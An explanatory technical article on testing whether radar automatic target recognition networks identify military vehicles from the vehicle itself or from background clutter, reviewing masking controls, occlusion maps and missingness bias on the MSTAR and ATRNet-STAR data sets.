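# Testing whether military image recognizers look at the target or its surroundings

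## What does it mean for a recognizer to look at the target?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that assigns an object in a sensor image to a class, such as a type of tank or truck. Engineers have worked on it for decades, especially for radar, because radar images are hard to read and trained analysts are scarce. They usually judge a recognizer by its accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly.

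A recognizer's accuracy doesn't show which part of the image it used. Suppose every tank in a collection stood on dry grass and every truck on wet grass. A model could score well by separating dry grass from wet, but it would then mistake a tank on wet grass for a truck. Researchers use the word "shortcut" for a cue that predicts the class in the collected data but not in general. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* finds no primary source for a popular anecdote in which an army network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of tanks from empty forest, though it gathers versions from as far back as 1992. The documented cases of shortcuts come mostly from radar images of parked vehicles.

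A neural network computes class scores from pixel values. It "looks at the target," figuratively, when those scores depend on pixels that would change if a different vehicle stood in the same place.

### From scene to label

The term ATR covers two jobs. *End-to-End ATR Leveraging Deep Learning* (Masarik, Kreucher and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the whole chain, which begins with a radar scene that might show an open field, four vehicles and a stand of trees. A detector slides a small window across the scene, compares the average power inside it with the average power in a ring around it, and flags places where the ratio passes a threshold. One neural network then rejects detections of trees and other clutter, another estimates which way the vehicle points, and a classifier identifies the vehicle.

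Other authors use the term only for the last step, in which a classifier receives a chip, a small image cut out around one detected object. Most research on radar ATR concerns this step, as does the worry about backgrounds. The detector has to use the surroundings because it finds objects by their contrast with what is around them, but the classifier doesn't need to.

A typical classifier takes a chip of 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 brightness values, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. It is trained on chips and class names, with no labels showing which pixels belong to the vehicle. If the ground separates the classes as well as the vehicle does, nothing in this procedure favours the vehicle over the ground. This is also true of newer designs with other forms of output. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic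 Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) adapted a model that takes an image and writes text, so that it outputs a name such as "BMP-2". The model reached 98% on radar chips. Its training text named and described the vehicle but did not give its location in the chip.

### The parts of a radar chip

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes gathered along the flight path into an image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. A pixel is bright where something reflects a lot of energy back to the antenna, so a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, without the colour or complete shape it would have in a photograph.

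Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divide a radar image chip into three regions. The target is the strong return at the centre. The shadow is the dark area on the side away from the radar, where the vehicle blocks the beam. The rest is background, or clutter, which consists of grass, soil and bushes, each with its own texture.

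The shadow's length depends on the vehicle's height and the depression angle, which is the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points. On flat ground, a point at height *h* casts a shadow of length *h* / tan(depression angle), so a turret top 2.5 metres up casts a shadow about 8.2 metres long at 17 degrees and 9.3 metres long at 15 degrees. Chips are much larger than the vehicles in them because they must also hold this shadow. Masarik and colleagues say that 128 by 128 pixels is enough to hold both in the most common data set. *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, 2021) gives the vehicles in that data set as 6 to 10 metres long and the resolution as 30 centimetres. A vehicle of that size spans a few dozen pixels and covers well under a tenth of the chip, and the rest is shadow and ground.

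### MSTAR and its standard experiment

That common data set is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US Air Force Research Laboratory, the defence research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratory produced it in 1995 and 1996. Its ten standard classes are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a larger successor with several kinds of scene, reports that more than half of SAR recognition studies still rely on MSTAR.

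In the standard experiment, models train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and are tested on images taken at 15 degrees. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) lists 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images, which show the vehicles from almost every degree of azimuth, the compass direction of view. Accuracy has been near 99% for years, and *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports 99.1% with a modern network. Chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing, is about 10% for ten equally common classes. MSTAR's classes are not quite equal, since the BMP-2 and T-72 classes pool three vehicles each, so a model that always answered "BMP-2" would score above 10%, though still far below 99%.

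### How the ground came to predict the class

The training and test images differ by little more than two degrees of depression angle. Masarik and colleagues point out that both sets show the same individual vehicles, down to the particular T-72, on the exact same patches of ground, and that they come from successive flight passes with the same sensor and image processing. Camus and colleagues add that almost all the azimuth angles match too.

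For example, a crew parks the only T-62 on a patch of grass, and an aircraft images it from all sides at 17 degrees and again at 15. Every T-62 chip in the training and test sets therefore contains that patch. The next vehicle stands on a different patch. If the patches differ in any way that radar can register, a recognizer can identify the tank from the grass about as well as from the turret. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, lists this background correlation among the data's major flaws.

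Li and colleagues point out that even on one flat grassland, the height, density and water content of vegetation alter its echo. They measured the signal-to-clutter ratio of each class, 20 log₁₀(*m*ₜ / *m*ᵪ), where *m*ₜ is the mean pixel value of the target region and *m*ᵪ that of the clutter. The ratio varies from class to class in much the same way in the training and test chips, so the brightness of the ground relative to the vehicle is a clue to the class. They then rescaled the clutter so that every chip's ratio fell at random within the same narrow range. Networks trained on these chips relied less on clutter, but the larger ones still relied on it. Rescaling leaves the texture of the grass intact, and Li and colleagues think this texture is the remaining cue.

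The collection site is a coarser clue. Ramirez and colleagues found in the file headers that their chips came from two campaigns, one at Redstone Arsenal in 1995 and one at Eglin Air Force Base in 1996. A model that recognized only the site would have to guess among the classes collected there. If a site has *k* equally common classes, that guess is right one time in *k*, so the model gets one class's worth of correct answers per site. With two sites and ten classes, its accuracy would be 20%, however the classes divide between the sites. Masarik and colleagues exceeded 70% using only the clutter in the chips, so the cue must be much finer than the site. Its exact origin is uncertain. Liu and colleagues place most of the public images at a single location, and Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain the correlation are not public.

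A shortcut can also involve something other than the ground. In an experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, the BMP-2 and BTR-70 caused the most errors. Both came from Redstone Arsenal, and they were the only two vehicles whose images the team had converted to JPEG itself. The team suspects that the model picked up something about the site or traces of image compression, but it cannot tell which from its results.

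### Three questions that need different tests

Discussions of background dependence often treat three questions as one.

| Question | What the answer describes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the background contain class information? | The data | Remove the target from every chip, then train and test a new model on what is left (a background-only control). |
| Does this trained model use that information? | The model | Hide or replace the background in chips given to the finished model, or map which pixels drive its scores. |
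| Does that use cause errors elsewhere? | The deployment | Test at a site that supplied no training images. |

A background-only control trains a new network on the ground alone, so it cannot replace a test of the finished model, which was trained on whole chips and could also use the vehicle. Networks vary considerably in how much they use the ground. Li and colleagues trained eight networks on MSTAR and estimated what share of each one's score came from the clutter. The shares ranged from 27% to 50%. These figures depend on what the experimenters put in place of hidden regions, but they treated all eight networks alike, so the spread is due to the networks and not to the data.

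A recognizer can also rely on the ground without making errors. Within MSTAR this reliance causes almost no errors, because the test chips contain the same ground as the training chips, so the standard test cannot detect it. Sometimes the background is even useful. Bulldozers appear on building sites more often than tanks do, and a recognizer that uses this association will be right more often while it holds, but the same reliance will cause errors when it no longer does.

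A drop in accuracy at a new site also doesn't show that the recognizer relied on the ground. Images from a new site usually show a different individual vehicle with different equipment, and often involve a different viewing angle or radar. Any of the similarities Masarik and colleagues list could have raised the original score.

### Where the target ends

All of these tests require someone to decide which pixels belong to the target, and in a radar chip that boundary is not sharp.

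A shadow falls on the ground outside the vehicle, but the vehicle determines its shape. Belloni and colleagues note that a shadow reveals the target's shape and height once the viewing geometry is known. A model that identifies a bulldozer from its shadow is using the bulldozer, so shadow should be treated separately from background. The two are hard to separate in the pixels because the inside of a shadow is nearly empty and its outline is visible only where the grass stops. Blacking out the grass erases that outline as well. If an experimenter instead blacks out the vehicle and its shadow along their exact edges, their silhouette remains visible against the grass.

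Multipath echoes are harder to deal with. A radar places an echo according to its travel time. A pulse that hits the ground and then the vehicle before returning to the antenna travels farther than a direct echo, so it appears as a bright spot where neither bounce took place. Part of the vehicle's signature can therefore fall on what looks like open grass. According to Belloni and colleagues, such echoes carry information about the height of the reflecting parts and so about the vehicle's three-dimensional structure. A recognizer that uses them is responding to the vehicle, but any test based on outlines will count it as responding to the background.

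Besides MSTAR, Belloni and colleagues used radar images of three scale-model vehicles, each about a metre and a half long, with different laboratory backgrounds for training and testing. A cue from shared ground should be weak or absent in such data. Even so, a network depended partly on the background for one range of viewing directions when it was trained without augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images to make a model less sensitive to position and noise. The researchers could not tell whether correlation or multipath caused this dependence.

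Distance from the vehicle helps separate the two explanations. A few extra bounces usually lengthen the path by a few metres at most, so multipath echoes should lie close to the vehicle, while the texture of a grass field extends to the edge of the chip. Blanking a generous square around the vehicle removes most of these echoes, but blanking only the area inside its outline does not. The outline is also an estimate. The outlines usually used for MSTAR, a set called SARbake, are made by projecting three-dimensional computer models into the radar's geometry, and Li and colleagues warn that some of them do not fully match the actual image. Where an outline is too tight, part of the vehicle remains in the supposed background.

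## Can a model name the vehicle after it has been removed?

In a background-only control, researchers remove the vehicle from every chip and train a new model on the rest. In a target-only control, they remove the ground instead and train on the vehicle alone. Each control requires one extra training run.

1. Choose a region around the vehicle large enough to cover it, and preferably its shadow too.
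2. Overwrite that region with a constant fill value, usually zero, in every training chip and every test chip.
3. Train a new model on the altered training chips, with the original class names as labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test chips and compare it with chance level.
5. Reverse the mask, so that only the region around the vehicle stays visible, and repeat the training and the test.

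The mask has to cover the vehicle in both the training and test chips. If a model is trained on whole chips, it may fail on masked ones because the black square is unfamiliar, not because the vehicle is missing. If it is trained on masked chips, the square is familiar and, since it is the same in every class, doesn't help distinguish them. If this model still identifies the vehicles far more often than chance, the visible pixels must predict the class in both the training and the test set.

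Chance level needs some care because MSTAR's classes are unequal in size. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with one vehicle per class and 2,426 test chips. The fuller version that Shaya uses adds 777 chips of other BMP-2s and T-72s. If those two classes share the extra chips about equally, a model that always answered "BMP-2" would score about 18%. Shaya also computed macro-F1, which guards against this by giving every class equal weight, and found it within one to three points of the accuracy in every case.

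### Early results on background alone

Schumacher and Rosenbach ran this kind of test well before neural networks became the usual choice for radar. In *ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR* (2004), they gave classifiers the target, the shadow or the background from image chips of five MSTAR classes, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Their nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test chip the class of the training chip it most resembles, scored 97.9% on whole chips, 93.6% on targets alone and 58.8% on shadows alone. On background alone it scored between 52% and 99.4%, depending on how much background remained.

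At the top of that range, the classifier did better without the vehicle than with it, probably because almost every test chip has a close match among the training chips, showing the same ground from nearly the same direction. A vehicle's radar echoes change sharply with small changes in angle, so the vehicle's pixels can make two such chips less alike.

A support vector machine, which fits boundaries between the classes instead of looking up the closest chip, reached only 41% to 54% on the same background, so the difference comes from the classifiers. A low background-only score may mean only that the classifier could not extract the information, and researchers who want to rule out a shortcut should try more than one classifier.

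Schumacher and Rosenbach also tested nine classes from a data set by the British company QinetiQ. Accuracy from the background alone was 29% to 65%, where chance is 11%, so the problem was not limited to the American MSTAR data. Liu and colleagues describe the QinetiQ set as less idealized than MSTAR, with off-centre vehicles and stronger clutter.

Many later researchers cropped MSTAR chips to the centre before training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, object that cropping removes much but not all of the clutter, and that the resulting accuracy may be higher than in operation. They instead used segmentation to isolate the targets. According to Shaya, they also trained a network on clutter alone and reached over 40% accuracy. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017), in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for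 ATR*, had already cited good classification of hidden targets as a sign of bias in MSTAR, and built a new data set.

### A modern network on two benchmarks

Shaya repeated the control with ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network pretrained on photographs. The network scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR chips. Shaya then set the central 96 by 96 pixels of every chip to zero, which left a frame 16 pixels wide, or 44% of the chip's area. A network trained on these frames named the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time. Both figures are means of three training runs with different random seeds.

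A smaller mask of 64 by 64 pixels left 75% of the chip visible, yet accuracy rose only to 74.9%. The class information is therefore not concentrated next to the vehicle, which counts against multipath echoes as the main source. The larger mask is also safer, because some shadow may have remained visible around the smaller one. The smaller mask's edge lies 32 pixels from the vehicle's centre, or at most 9.6 metres at MSTAR's resolution of 30 centimetres, and a turret's shadow can be about that long.

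The effect does not depend on a large pretrained network. Shaya also trained a small network from scratch, which scored 80.6% on whole chips, 61.8% on the 16-pixel frames, and 39.9% when the visible frame was 8 pixels wide.

Even on ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene, Shaya's network could often name the vehicle after it had been removed. On the standard split, it scored 90.8% on whole chips and 63.3% with an 80-pixel square around the vehicle removed, against a chance level of 2.5%. The whole-chip score is below the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues report for a ConvNeXt because Shaya trained on at most 800 chips per class. The same limit applied to the masked chips, so it does not distort the comparison between whole and masked chips.

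Varied scenes did not remove the shortcut because the standard split puts every scene in both the training and test sets. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing. They also moved the vehicles only occasionally, to save time and money. The radar recorded each view in four polarizations, which are combinations of the wave's orientation on sending and on receiving. If the random draw treated these as separate chips, a test chip had a 2.7% chance (0.3³) that the other three chips of the same view all went to the test set too. About 97% of test chips would then have a training chip that shows the same vehicle on the same ground from the same viewpoint. Shaya declined to re-split any data at random because near-duplicates would land in both sets, but the standard split already has this weakness.

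Recognizing the kind of scene would help very little. Three of the five scenes contain all 40 vehicle types, and the other two contain 11 types each but supply only about 8.5% of the chips. A model that used only the kind of scene would be right about 3% of the time. As in MSTAR, the cue must be much finer, down to the spot where a particular vehicle stood. It was also specific to the training scenes, since it almost vanished in scenes that Shaya kept out of training.

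Shaya puts the background-only scores at about seven times chance on MSTAR and 25 times chance on ATRNet-STAR. The newer set, ATRNet-STAR, looks far worse by this measure mostly because it has more classes. A perfect score would be 40 times chance on ATRNet-STAR but only 10 times chance on MSTAR. A fairer comparison is the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score that the model covers, (accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance).

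| Data and classifier | Chance | Background-only accuracy | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 5 classes, nearest neighbour (2004) | 20% | 52–99.4% | 40–99% |
| MSTAR, 5 classes, support vector machine (2004) | 20% | 41–54% | 26–43% |
| QinetiQ, 9 classes (2004) | 11% | 29–65% | 20–61% |
| MSTAR, 10 classes, ConvNeXt (2026) | 10% | 73.3% | 70% |
| ATRNet-STAR, 40 classes, ConvNeXt (2026) | 2.5% | 63.3% | 62% |

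On this measure ATRNet-STAR is slightly better than MSTAR. The masks and training differ too much for a finer ranking of the rows.

### Clues that the mask leaves behind

A mask that follows each vehicle's exact edge can reveal the class by itself, because a new model can learn to tell a bulldozer-shaped hole from a tank-shaped one without using the grass. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes this effect in photographs, where the mask's shape helps a network most with distinctively outlined objects such as sunglasses and obelisks. Retraining makes the problem worse, because the new model can learn to use any class information in the mask. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that when removed pixels all take a reserved value, a retrained classifier can recover the mask and may reach high accuracy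 from the location of those pixels alone.

Schumacher and Rosenbach obtained 99.4% from background alone. If they removed the target and shadow along their edges, each hole had the shape of its vehicle, and a nearest-neighbour classifier could match the holes. Their shadow result suggests that this would not explain the whole score, since the classifier scored only 58.8% on chips that showed just the shadow, which is little more than an outline. However, a hole in the shape of both target and shadow would carry more information than the shadow alone. Unless the masks were the same for every vehicle, 99.4% is best read as an upper limit on what the ground contributed.

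Shaya avoided the problem by using a square of the same size for every chip in a data set, so a bus leaves a hole the same size as a small car does. Random flips and shifts of up to 8 pixels during training also kept the network from relying on pixel-for-pixel matches, which a nearest-neighbour classifier can do.

Contrast scaling can also reveal information about the removed vehicle, though less obviously. Shaya stretched the brightness of each chip between its 1st and 99th percentiles. The brightest 1% of a 128×128-pixel chip is only 164 pixels, and most of them are likely to lie on the vehicle. If the percentiles came from the whole chip, a strongly reflecting vehicle would make the surrounding grass darker, even after the vehicle was masked. The masked chip would still contain information about the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, which differs between classes in MSTAR.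 Shaya therefore computed the percentiles from the visible pixels only.

The position of the mask could also be a clue. MSTAR's vehicles stand at the centre of the chip, but Liu and colleagues gave each ATRNet-STAR vehicle a random offset, and the mask follows the vehicle. A long lorry, for example, may have less room to move within the chip than a small car. Shaya tested this by training a network on only a map of the masked pixels. This mask-position control scored 5.2%, twice chance level, so the position gives some information about the vehicle, but far too little to account for 63.3%.

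None of these precautions proves that the remaining cue is grass or soil. Every pixel in a chip also carries traces of the flight, the receiver's noise and the image processing. The JPEG conversion that Ramirez and colleagues suspected of contributing to their own errors would also affect the frame around a mask. Whether the cue comes from the ground or from these traces hardly matters for detecting a shortcut, because neither is part of the vehicle. But it matters for fixing the shortcut, because parking the vehicles on more kinds of ground would not remove a processing trace.

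### How much ground is left in a target-only chip?

Shaya's target-only networks scored 98.5% on MSTAR and 87.3% on ATRNet-STAR. However, the label "target-only" is imprecise. On ATRNet-STAR, the visible square measures 80 by 80 pixels (6,400 in all), while the median bounding box around a vehicle measures 45 by 45 (2,025), so about 68% of the square lies outside the box and shows ground or shadow.

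The real share is higher still, because the boxes are upright rectangles and include ground in their corners when a vehicle stands at an angle. A vehicle three times as long as it is wide fills only 37.5% of its box at 45 degrees. Vehicles don't fill much more of the image in MSTAR. Dong and colleagues put them at roughly 40 by 40 pixels, so about 61% of a 64-pixel square is something else.

Nearby ground could therefore have raised the target-only scores, but it seems to have added little on MSTAR. Shaya narrowed the visible square for the small network from 80 to 48 pixels, which removed most of the remaining ground, and accuracy went from 77.7% to 78.9%. Shaya also cites a 2018 experiment by Heiligers and Huizing, who isolated the target with segmentation masks and reported 97.2%. A tight mask reveals the vehicle's silhouette, but this is less of a problem here than in a background-only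 control because the silhouette is part of the target. No comparable check exists for ATRNet-STAR, so its 87.3% is less certain.

### A network pretrained on radar images

ConvNeXt learned its first features from photographs. A network trained first on radar images might have better features for vehicles and depend less on the ground. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) built such a network in *SARATR-X*, using 186,600 unlabelled images from 14 radar data sets. They hid parts of each image and trained the network to predict edge features of the hidden parts. They combined many data sets partly because MSTAR ties its vehicle classes to particular locations.

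Shaya fine-tuned SARATR-X on the same masked and unmasked chips as ConvNeXt. The two networks were nearly equal on whole chips, but SARATR-X did better on background alone in every run, scoring 79.2% against ConvNeXt's 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya suggests that predicting hidden parts of radar images teaches a network to represent terrain texture, but did not test this.

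Li and colleagues trained SARATR-X on all the images in 14 data sets, including 14,577 from MSTAR. The model had therefore already trained, without class names, on the ground that appears in the MSTAR test chips, which may explain some of its 5.9-point lead on MSTAR. ATRNet-STAR was not among the 14 sets, so the 4.2-point lead there is better evidence. Some of that lead may still come from the training setup, because Shaya enlarged the chips from 128 to 224 pixels only for SARATR-X and did not search for the best settings for either network.

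### When more background lowers accuracy

Results from Dong and colleagues seem to contradict this. They ran two older networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on MSTAR chips masked to show only a central square 40, 64, 88 or 128 pixels wide. Accuracy fell steadily as more background was shown. They concluded that background interferes with learning and cannot improve recognition.

The background-only scores rule out the second part of that conclusion for MSTAR, since a model that can name 73% of the vehicles from the ground alone has gained something from it. The first part may well be true of the networks Dong and colleagues used. VGG16 scored 92.8% on whole chips and ResNet18 scored 95.7%, both well short of the usual 99%. They were trained on 2,747 chips without augmentation. A large network can fit accidental details in so few chips, and a wider view of the ground adds more such details. A third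 network, A-ConvNet, reached 98.4% after training on random 88-pixel patches of the same chips. Shaya's ConvNeXt scored 99.1% on whole chips and lost 0.6 points when most of the ground was removed.

Extra ground can therefore raise or lower the standard score, depending on how well the network was trained. The direction of the change doesn't reliably show how much the network uses the ground, because a network can use a real correlation in the grass and still lose accuracy overall if it has also fitted noise there.

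Dong and colleagues' proposed remedy has the same problem. They add a second network that weights the first one's features and is meant to suppress those from the background. This raised VGG16's accuracy from 92.8% to 98.6% on the standard test. But the test chips show the same ground as the training chips, so higher accuracy on this test cannot show that the background matters less. The gain could come from better use of the vehicle, better use of the ground or the added network itself.

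### Available information and used information

A high background-only score shows that the ground carries class information, but a model trained on whole chips can also use the vehicle. On MSTAR, one of Shaya's networks identified 98.5% of the vehicles from the target square, and another identified 73.3% from the outer frame. These shares add up to 171.8%, so both networks must have been right on at least 71.8% of the test chips, and for those chips either region is enough. A network trained on whole chips could therefore reach 99.1% accuracy by using the vehicle almost exclusively or by drawing heavily on the ground, and the score wouldn't show which it did.

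*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that findings about a retrained model may not hold for the original. This limits the support for Shaya's conclusion that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. The scores show only that SARATR-X can extract more class information from the background after training on background alone. Testing whether it also does so with the vehicle in view requires the network trained on whole chips.

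## What happens when parts of the image are hidden from a trained model?

To find out which regions a network trained on whole chips relies on, researchers hide part of each test chip and record how the network's output changes. This method, called test-time masking, requires only another pass through the test set. Because it involves no retraining, its result applies to the same network that might go into service.

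1. Take a network trained on whole chips and measure its accuracy on the normal test set.
2. Choose a region, such as the vehicle, its shadow or the ground.
3. Overwrite that region with a fill value in every test chip, and leave the training chips alone.
4. Run the same network on the altered chips and compare the results.

For a single chip *x*, the effect of hiding region *p* is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *p* filled), where *f* is the network's score for the correct class. A large positive difference suggests the network was using *p*.

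The weakness of this test is that the network responds to the fill, the pixel values that replace the hidden region, as well as to the rest of the image. The experimenter can't leave the region out because a convolutional network needs a number at every pixel. Unlike a network retrained on masked chips, this one was not trained on images containing the fill.

### Seven versions of every chip

Belloni and colleagues ran this test on MSTAR with AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They took a version pretrained on photographs and trained it further on randomly shifted radar chips. It scored 98% on whole chips. They used the SARbake outlines to divide each test chip into target, shadow and background, and blacked out every combination of one or two regions. The table gives the percentage accuracy for all ten classes together and for six of them.

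| Visible regions | All classes | T-72 | BRDM-2 | BTR-70 | D7 | ZIL-131 | ZSU-23-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 98 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| Shadow and background (target hidden) | 27 | 0 | 88 | 29 | 0 | 97 | 4 |
| Target and background (shadow hidden) | 65 | 94 | 13 | 98 | 15 | 74 | 72 |
| Target and shadow | 33 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 87 | 34 | 99 |
| Target only | 34 | 16 | 3 | 6 | 88 | 36 | 99 |
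| Shadow only | 16 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 80 | 48 | 4 |
| Background only | 23 | 0 | 37 | 70 | 0 | 97 | 4 |

Hiding the background lowers the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the target does, by 65 points compared with 71. With only the target visible, accuracy is 34%, but networks retrained on the target alone exceed 97%, so the vehicle's pixels contain enough information to identify it. The original network may do poorly when the grass is blacked out because it learned to depend on the grass, or because a large black area disrupts it whatever it has learned. Overall accuracy can't separate these explanations, but the scores for single classes help.

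The D7 bulldozer looks like a case of disruption. It scores between 80% and 88% in all three versions with black ground, including the one that shows only its shadow, and at most 15% in the three masked versions where the ground is visible. Belloni and colleagues take the 80% as a sign that the network uses the bulldozer's shadow, but more likely the network tends to answer "D7" when a chip is mostly black. If it used the shadow, the shadow should also help when it lies on grass, where its outline is easier to see, but the score there is zero.

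The results for the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun are more convincing. The network recognizes it at least 72% of the time in every version of the image that includes the target and 4% of the time in every version that doesn't. This pattern supports Belloni and colleagues' conclusion that the network bases this decision on the target.

Black is also a poor way to remove a shadow, because a radar shadow is nearly black already. When the ground is black too, adding the shadow to the target changes the accuracy only from 34% to 33%, since the shadow has nothing to stand out against. When the ground is visible, painting the shadow black lowers accuracy by 33 points overall and by 86 points for the BRDM-2 scout car, even though it barely changes the pixels. The network may be using the faint signal inside the shadow, or it may be sensitive to a perfectly uniform patch. Misplaced outlines could also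 have clipped part of a vehicle. Belloni and colleagues suggest repeating the test with fill values that follow the distribution of the clutter.

### Sliding a patch across the chip

To make an occlusion map, the experimenter moves a small patch across the image, records how the model's output changes at each position, and draws those changes as a picture. The method doesn't require an outline of the vehicle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits Zeiler and Fergus with introducing it for convolutional networks.

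Belloni and colleagues extended this method from single images to whole classes. They rotated and shifted the MSTAR chips so that every vehicle was in the centre and faced right, and trained another AlexNet on these aligned chips, which scored 98.5%. They then placed a black square of 11 by 11 pixels at the same position in all test chips of a class and measured the share that the network still classified correctly. That share set the brightness of the 5 by 5 pixels in the map that corresponded to the centre of the square. They moved the square by 5 pixels at a time and repeated the measurement to complete the map. Dark areas in the map show where covering the image reduced accuracy most.

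At MSTAR's resolution the square is 3.3 metres wide, which is wide enough to cover a tank's turret but not the whole tank. For several classes, including the T-72, the BMP-2 and the ZSU-23-4, the darkest area of the map was around the turret, and for the D7 it included the cabin and the blade. When the researchers grouped the chips by viewing direction instead of class, the side facing the radar usually mattered most. That side returns the strongest echoes, so these maps are consistent with a network that relies on the vehicle itself.

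In the BRDM-2 and BTR-70 maps, by contrast, the network recognized the vehicle more often when the square covered the vehicle than when it covered the surroundings. Belloni and colleagues attribute this to MSTAR's background correlation, and count both clutter and shadow as background here.

The region scores suggest that the model relies on different cues for the two vehicles. The BTR-70 still scores 98% when its shadow is hidden and 70% when only the ground remains, which suggests that the model uses the ground. The BRDM-2 falls to 13% without its shadow and scores 88% on shadow and ground together, which suggests that the model uses the shadow at least as much as the ground. The BRDM-2's map may therefore reflect the shadow, a legitimate cue. The map cannot separate shadow from ground because the chips are rotated so that every vehicle faces right, which leaves the shadows falling in all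 directions. A given spot beside the vehicle is then shadow in some chips and grass in others.

Even the BTR-70 result is hard to interpret, because the score falls from 70% with only the ground visible to 29% when the vehicle's shadow is also visible. Adding information about the vehicle should not make it harder to recognize, so some of the drop must come from how the blacked-out areas combine with the rest of the image.

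Training also affected the maps. A network trained on the aligned chips without random shifts scored 95.1%, and seemed to depend more on the background than on the vehicle for some classes, including the 2S1 howitzer and the ZIL-131 truck.

Occlusion maps probably understate how much a model relies on the ground as a whole. The square hides 121 of the chip's 16,384 pixels, or 0.7%. It can cover most of a turret but only a sliver of a field, so if the model relies on the texture of the grass, plenty of grass is still visible. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) describes the same problem in aerial and satellite scenes, where a patch smaller than the area of a class may leave the score for that class unchanged. A larger patch hides more grass but also covers several parts of the vehicle together. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence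 (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which covers similar maps of tissue images, recommends repeating the test with several patch sizes.

### When one class is the default answer

The ZIL-131 map had no critical area. Belloni and colleagues offer two explanations. Because the truck is long, a small square may hide one useful part while others stay visible. Alternatively, the network may label an image "ZIL" whenever the classification is uncertain.

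The second explanation would also affect the region scores. The network correctly labels 97% of the ZIL trucks when only the ground is visible. This could reflect extreme dependence on the background, but a network that labeled every damaged chip "ZIL" would score 100% on ZIL trucks without using the ground.

The network still distinguishes some classes after the target and shadow are removed. If its answers were unrelated to what was in the chip, it would give each answer at the same rate for every vehicle, and its ten class scores would add up to 100%. The background-only scores add up to 227%, and the ZIL-131 and BTR-70 alone account for 167%. However, the network scores zero on the T-62, T-72 and D7, and it could have answered "ZIL" for all of those chips. A table of its wrong answers for each class would show whether it did.

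If a network can still tell the classes apart after the vehicle and its shadow are blacked out, it could be using the ground or the outline of the hole. In radar images, black means that no echo came back, so a blacked-out vehicle joined to its blacked-out shadow looks like one large shadow. The network has seen shadows in training, though never holes like these.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* describes this skew towards a few answers in photographs. Its experiments blacked out random patches of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As more patches were blacked out, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, increasingly gave answers such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which look more like a grid of black squares than like the original objects. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed answers had little to do with what was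 still visible. The network often changed its answer even when the patches covered the least relevant parts of the image.

The skew can be measured without knowing which pixels matter. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use the formula

bias = Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of whole images that the model assigns to class *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share of masked images. The result is zero if masking leaves the overall mix of answers unchanged. If ten equally common classes collapse into a single answer, it is ln 10, or about 2.3. In one of their examples, a model that had correctly found a brain tumour in a scan switched to "healthy" when black patches covered other parts of the scan and the tumour was still visible.

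Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction that takes little compute. It leaves the network unchanged and fits a linear formula to its class scores, so that the corrected answer on a masked image matches the original answer on the whole image. With ten classes, the formula has 110 parameters. On medical images, text and tables, it reduced the skew about as well as retraining, and often better.

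The correction has a drawback for background tests. Because it is fitted to masked images with known correct answers, it can learn to use class information in the background that the original network did not use. The corrected network would then be partly a background-only control.

### How much damage the fill does by itself

Black patches can also raise a score. Klotz and colleagues blacked out part of a field in an aerial photograph, and the model's confidence that the image contained farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. Taken literally, this would mean that the hidden part of the field had been evidence against farmland.

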